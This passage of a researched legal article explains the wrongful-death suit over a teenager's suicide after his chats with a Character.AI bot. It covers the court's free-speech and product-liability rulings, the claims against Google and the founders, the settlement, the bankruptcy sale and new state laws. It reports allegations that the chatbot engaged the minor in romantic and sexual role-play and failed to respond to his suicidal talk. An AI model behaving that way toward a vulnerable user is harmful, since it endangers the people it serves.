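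The rule has exceptions that let a judge admit evidence of a later fix, for example to contradict a witness or to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. Garcia's lawyers used the App Store's 17+ rating for the second purpose, arguing that it proved a warning had been possible. The changes, including the new rating, all came after Sewell's death, so the rule would have applied to them at trial. If Character Technologies had conceded that it could have added the safeguards sooner, the jury might never have heard about the later changes.

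## How the court ruled and how the case ended

Anne Conway, of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, was the only judge to rule on the substance of Garcia's case. Her *Order* (2025) decided whether the case could go ahead. She signed it on 20 May 2025, and it was entered on the docket of case 6:24-cv-01903 the next day, so sources give both dates. It addresses the first amended complaint, which Garcia's lawyers filed in November 2024.

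Conway's account of Sewell's last months repeats the allegations in the amended complaint, which she had to take as true at this stage. They are not findings, though they read like them. Her account also gives the wrong year, 2025, for his last messages.

### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred every claim. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, Character Technologies argued in its motion that courts had "consistently applied the First Amendment to dismiss" suits over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. ABA Journal reported that the company compared the case to a 1980s suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne, in which parents blamed one of his songs for their son's death.

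The company relied on its users' right to receive speech. It compared chats on the app with conversations with computer-controlled characters in video games and with other people on social media, both of which courts had protected. Garcia's lawyers replied that the company could not assert its users' rights. They also argued that a chatbot's predictive text was not speech, and that even if it were, the First Amendment would not protect output this harmful, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

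Conway sided with the company on the first point, letting it argue on behalf of Character.AI's users because Garcia wanted to restrict what they could receive. Sellers can sometimes defend their customers' rights in court. The Supreme Court, for example, once let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that stopped men under 21, but not women of the same age, from buying weak beer.

Conway was not convinced that their right covered the characters' replies. The company had compared chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court protected because they communicate ideas through things like dialogue and plot, but she thought it had not explained how the two were alike. She reasoned that words must be expressive to count as speech, and wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) were speech.

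Conway took her main argument from a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media moderation. Barrett wrote that if a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out a choice made by people at the company. If the company instead tells an AI tool to remove anything "hateful" and the tool determines what that means, Barrett wrote, it is less clear that a person has chosen to exclude any particular view. Conway thought the characters' replies were closer to the second case, and she was "not prepared to hold" that they were speech "at this stage".

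Conway left open whether the chatbot's output was speech, and the company could have raised the question again later with evidence. Some accounts made her ruling sound more final. Courthouse News reported that she had said the company's language models were not speech, and Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented Garcia, wrote that she had concluded that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires.

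The law professor Eric Goldman sharply criticized Conway's reasoning in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He wrote that speech is stringing words together, and that Conway should have asked who was speaking. He partly blamed the defendants, who argued only about listeners' rights and avoided saying whether the company published the replies. Saying that it did might have hurt them in a defamation case, but would have let the company claim free-speech rights of its own. He also pointed out that Barrett wrote only for herself, so her opinion did not bind Conway.

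Barrett's distinction is the best defence of the ruling. If the First Amendment protects people's choices about what to say, it is hard to find such a choice behind the replies Sewell received, since nobody at the company picked the words. Garcia's lawyers had to be careful with this argument because they also argued that the replies were the company's own content and so were not protected by Section 230. The two positions are compatible, because a manufacturer can be responsible for what its machine produces without having meant to say anything.

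But the defence doesn't fully answer the argument about users, because people can have an interest in reading something whoever or whatever wrote it. Conway quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment refers to speech, "not speakers", when she let the company rely on its users' rights, but a few pages later she looked for a human being who had made an expressive choice.

The defendants wanted to appeal immediately. Parties usually have to wait until a case is over to appeal, but a federal judge can allow an earlier appeal on an important legal question. FIRE, a free-speech group, urged Conway to allow one in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), calling the issue "dispositive", meaning that it would decide the case. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two digital rights groups, also supported an appeal in their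 *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Conway refused in July. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she said that the case would go forward even if the appeal court reversed her.

### Whether the app is a product

The defendants said that Character.AI was a service, so strict liability did not apply. Garcia's lawyers answered that it could be partly a service and partly a product. The legal text that Florida courts follow doesn't define a product but gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts elsewhere had mostly refused to treat words and ideas as products, including in suits over a violent video game and *Dungeons & Dragons*. However, a Florida trial court had allowed a product claim by someone hit by a Lyft driver. The claim was that the company's app was defective and had distracted the driver, and it did not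 concern any idea in the app.

Conway made the same distinction, ruling that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it.

Garcia's allegation that the app did not confirm users' ages concerns the product rather than the characters' speech. A jury could assess it without reading any of the chats, and the company could add an age check without changing anything a character said.

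If Garcia had argued only that Sewell was harmed by the Daenerys character's request that he ignore the interest of other women, strict liability would not have covered her claim. She would have been objecting to the content of a love story, much as a parent might object to a novel.

Much of Garcia's case was harder to classify as being about either design or content. Conway treated human mannerisms such as "Uhm" as part of the design, although they are also words in the chat. She also treated users' inability to exclude indecent content as a design issue, although a filter has to examine what the characters say. She then reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Applied broadly, this reasoning would let a plaintiff recast a complaint about almost any harmful reply as one about a missing safeguard.

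Goldman called the line illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argued that the First Amendment barred the government from requiring age checks online, so an app could not be defective for lacking them. That argument became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, though it did not decide whether a state could require them for chatbots.

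A jury could still apply the distinction between the app's design and its characters' words by asking whether a proposed fix depends on what the characters say. Age checks, parental controls and time limits do not, but a filter for talk of suicide does, and that was the safeguard most relevant to Sewell's last conversations.

### Negligence and emotional distress

To sue for negligence, Garcia needed to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida law does not usually hold one person responsible for another's suicide unless the first had custody of the second, as a hospital has of a patient. Conway accepted that nobody at the company had that kind of control over Sewell, but she found a duty on the basis that people who create a foreseeable risk and can control it must take care to reduce it. In the amended complaint, Garcia repeatedly alleged that the defendants had known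 about the risks.

The claim under Florida's law against the online sexual exploitation of children survived mainly because neither side had properly argued whether a text role-play could count as simulated sexual activity. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known the dangers.

Conway dismissed one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for this claim, and all the conduct here took place online. Sewell's mother was also suing over her own distress, but the conduct was directed at Sewell and she was not present for it.

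### Google and the founders

The first of Garcia's two main theories about Google was that it had supplied a component of a defective product. Conway said it would not be enough to make Google a component maker if the founders had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, since Google had made that technology public. But Garcia had alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. Those allegations, if true, were enough to make Google a possible component maker.

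The second theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. This required that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially helped with it. Conway inferred that Google might have known, because its own researchers had allegedly studied the dangers of its models. On substantial help, she contrasted the case with *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided terrorists by running services open to everyone. Google, by contrast, had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

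The inference about Google's knowledge is the weaker part. Google staff could have worried that people would read too much into LaMDA's replies and still not have known, two years later, that another company's app was defective. Goldman noted that Google might have believed one of the companies had since dealt with the problem. He also feared that the component theory could expose a company to strict liability just for letting others build on its language model. Conway did not go that far, because she relied on allegations that Google was unusually closely involved.

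Conway narrowed the claim that Google had unjustly profited from Sewell's data. She ruled that receiving a model trained on his chats was too indirect a benefit to support the claim. She let the claim continue on the allegation that Google received the chats themselves, but noted that discovery might prove this untrue.

Alphabet left the case at Garcia's request. Her lawyers said at a hearing in April 2025 that they wanted to drop the company without prejudice, which left her free to sue it again. Conway therefore never ruled on what part Alphabet had played.

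Shazeer and De Freitas argued that a Florida court had no authority over them personally. Garcia's lawyers conceded that the ordinary rules did not give the court authority over the two men, but relied on an exception called "alter ego". It applies when owners control a company so completely that it has no real independence, and misuse it in a way that causes the injury. Conway thought the allegations could "conceivably" meet this test, including the claim that the founders had set up the company to avoid Google's safety rules. She gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence before the founders could raise the objection again.

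One of them did so in August 2025, saying he had never done business in Florida, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Garcia opposed his motion in December, and the parties settled a month later, before the court ruled on it.

### The settlement and dismissal

The order allowed the case to move into full discovery, but little of what the two sides exchanged became public. The plaintiffs' filing about Sewell's other message to the Daenerys character is one of the few exceptions. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2026.

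Most of these dates come from *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), which summarises the dockets of this and related cases up to 25 October 2026.

- 7 January 2026: The parties tell the court that they have agreed in principle to a settlement reached through mediation. The court dismisses the case but gives them 90 days to finalise the deal or seek to reopen the case.
- July 2026: A California probate court approves a "global settlement" between the same defendants and numerous claimants.
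- 11 October 2026: A referee approves the individual settlements.
- 12 October 2026: Character Technologies files for Chapter 11.
- 15 October 2026: Sewell's parents dismiss their case with prejudice.

The two approvals appear in a notice that a plaintiff filed in a related New York case. The Florida notice refers only to "receipt of all required court approvals", so these were probably the same two approvals. The Social Media Victims Law Center had said in January that it had settled all its claims against the company, the founders and Google over harm to children, Legal Newsline reported.

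The settlement terms are not on the docket, so outsiders cannot tell how much money was paid, if any, or whether Google paid part of it. The size of a payment would be poor evidence of what caused Sewell's death, since defendants also settle to avoid legal costs, publicity and the risk of a large verdict.

The referee approved the settlements one day before Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. The timing may have mattered to the families, because a bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims have to wait alongside its other creditors.

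No appeals court will now review Conway's order in this case. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expected prolonged litigation over the questions the settlements left open. The court never ruled on Garcia's request that the company delete models trained on improperly obtained data.

### The bankruptcy and the sale

Those models are now among the assets for sale. Character Technologies had already found a buyer for part of its technology when it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. The bankruptcy court approved the rules for an auction on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

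Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company created in Delaware the day before Character Technologies chose it, made the opening bid of $10 million for the app itself. Character Technologies tried to keep the bidder's backers secret. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge required Character Technologies to name them, and it identified Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By then, 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale. They said Character Technologies held chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

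Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Both figures are a small fraction of the company's 2023 valuation. The buyer would get the brand, the app, the AI models and adult users' accounts, while Disney would get its licence and certain of the company's legal claims.

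As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved either deal. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete both sales around the end of the month. If the Smirks and Pangs deal falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the app.

The company denied reports that it was selling data to a data buyer and said that no under-18 accounts or their data would go to Smirks and Pangs. But it could only withhold accounts it knew belonged to minors, and children who gave a false date of birth may have accounts marked as adult. Removing the accounts also would not remove what the models had already learned from children's conversations, which Garcia's deletion request addressed.

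### Later lawsuits and new laws

After Garcia sued, families in Texas, Colorado and New York filed similar suits against Character Technologies. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) counted more than two dozen suits against OpenAI and other chatbot makers in the year and a half to May 2026. Garcia's case directly influenced at least one of them. Meetali Jain, one of her lawyers, told a bereaved couple that suing could make OpenAI change when publicity had not, citing the safety changes Character.AI made after Garcia sued. The couple then sued OpenAI.

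Garcia's suit also prompted several states to investigate Character Technologies, according to the Illinois Attorney General. It is less closely connected to the state cases against OpenAI. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the states' claims echoed earlier ones against Meta, which had settled with states in August.

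Conway's order has given other plaintiffs a model for suing over a chatbot's design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, treats the order as an extension of the social media addiction cases, in which plaintiffs challenged features such as endless scrolling. But other judges do not have to follow the order, and the Texas case against Character Technologies ended without a ruling on the merits. By late October 2026, Moen had found no court that held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

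In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025, Garcia warned that chatbots' memory could capture "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Six weeks later, Character Technologies said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. Fortune (2026) linked that decision to the growing number of lawsuits and said it might also protect the company from new ones.

In California, Garcia campaigned for Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. People harmed by a violation can sue. These reminders would have reached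 Sewell during his longest sessions, but a procedure triggered only by explicit mentions of suicide could still have missed the phrase "coming home".
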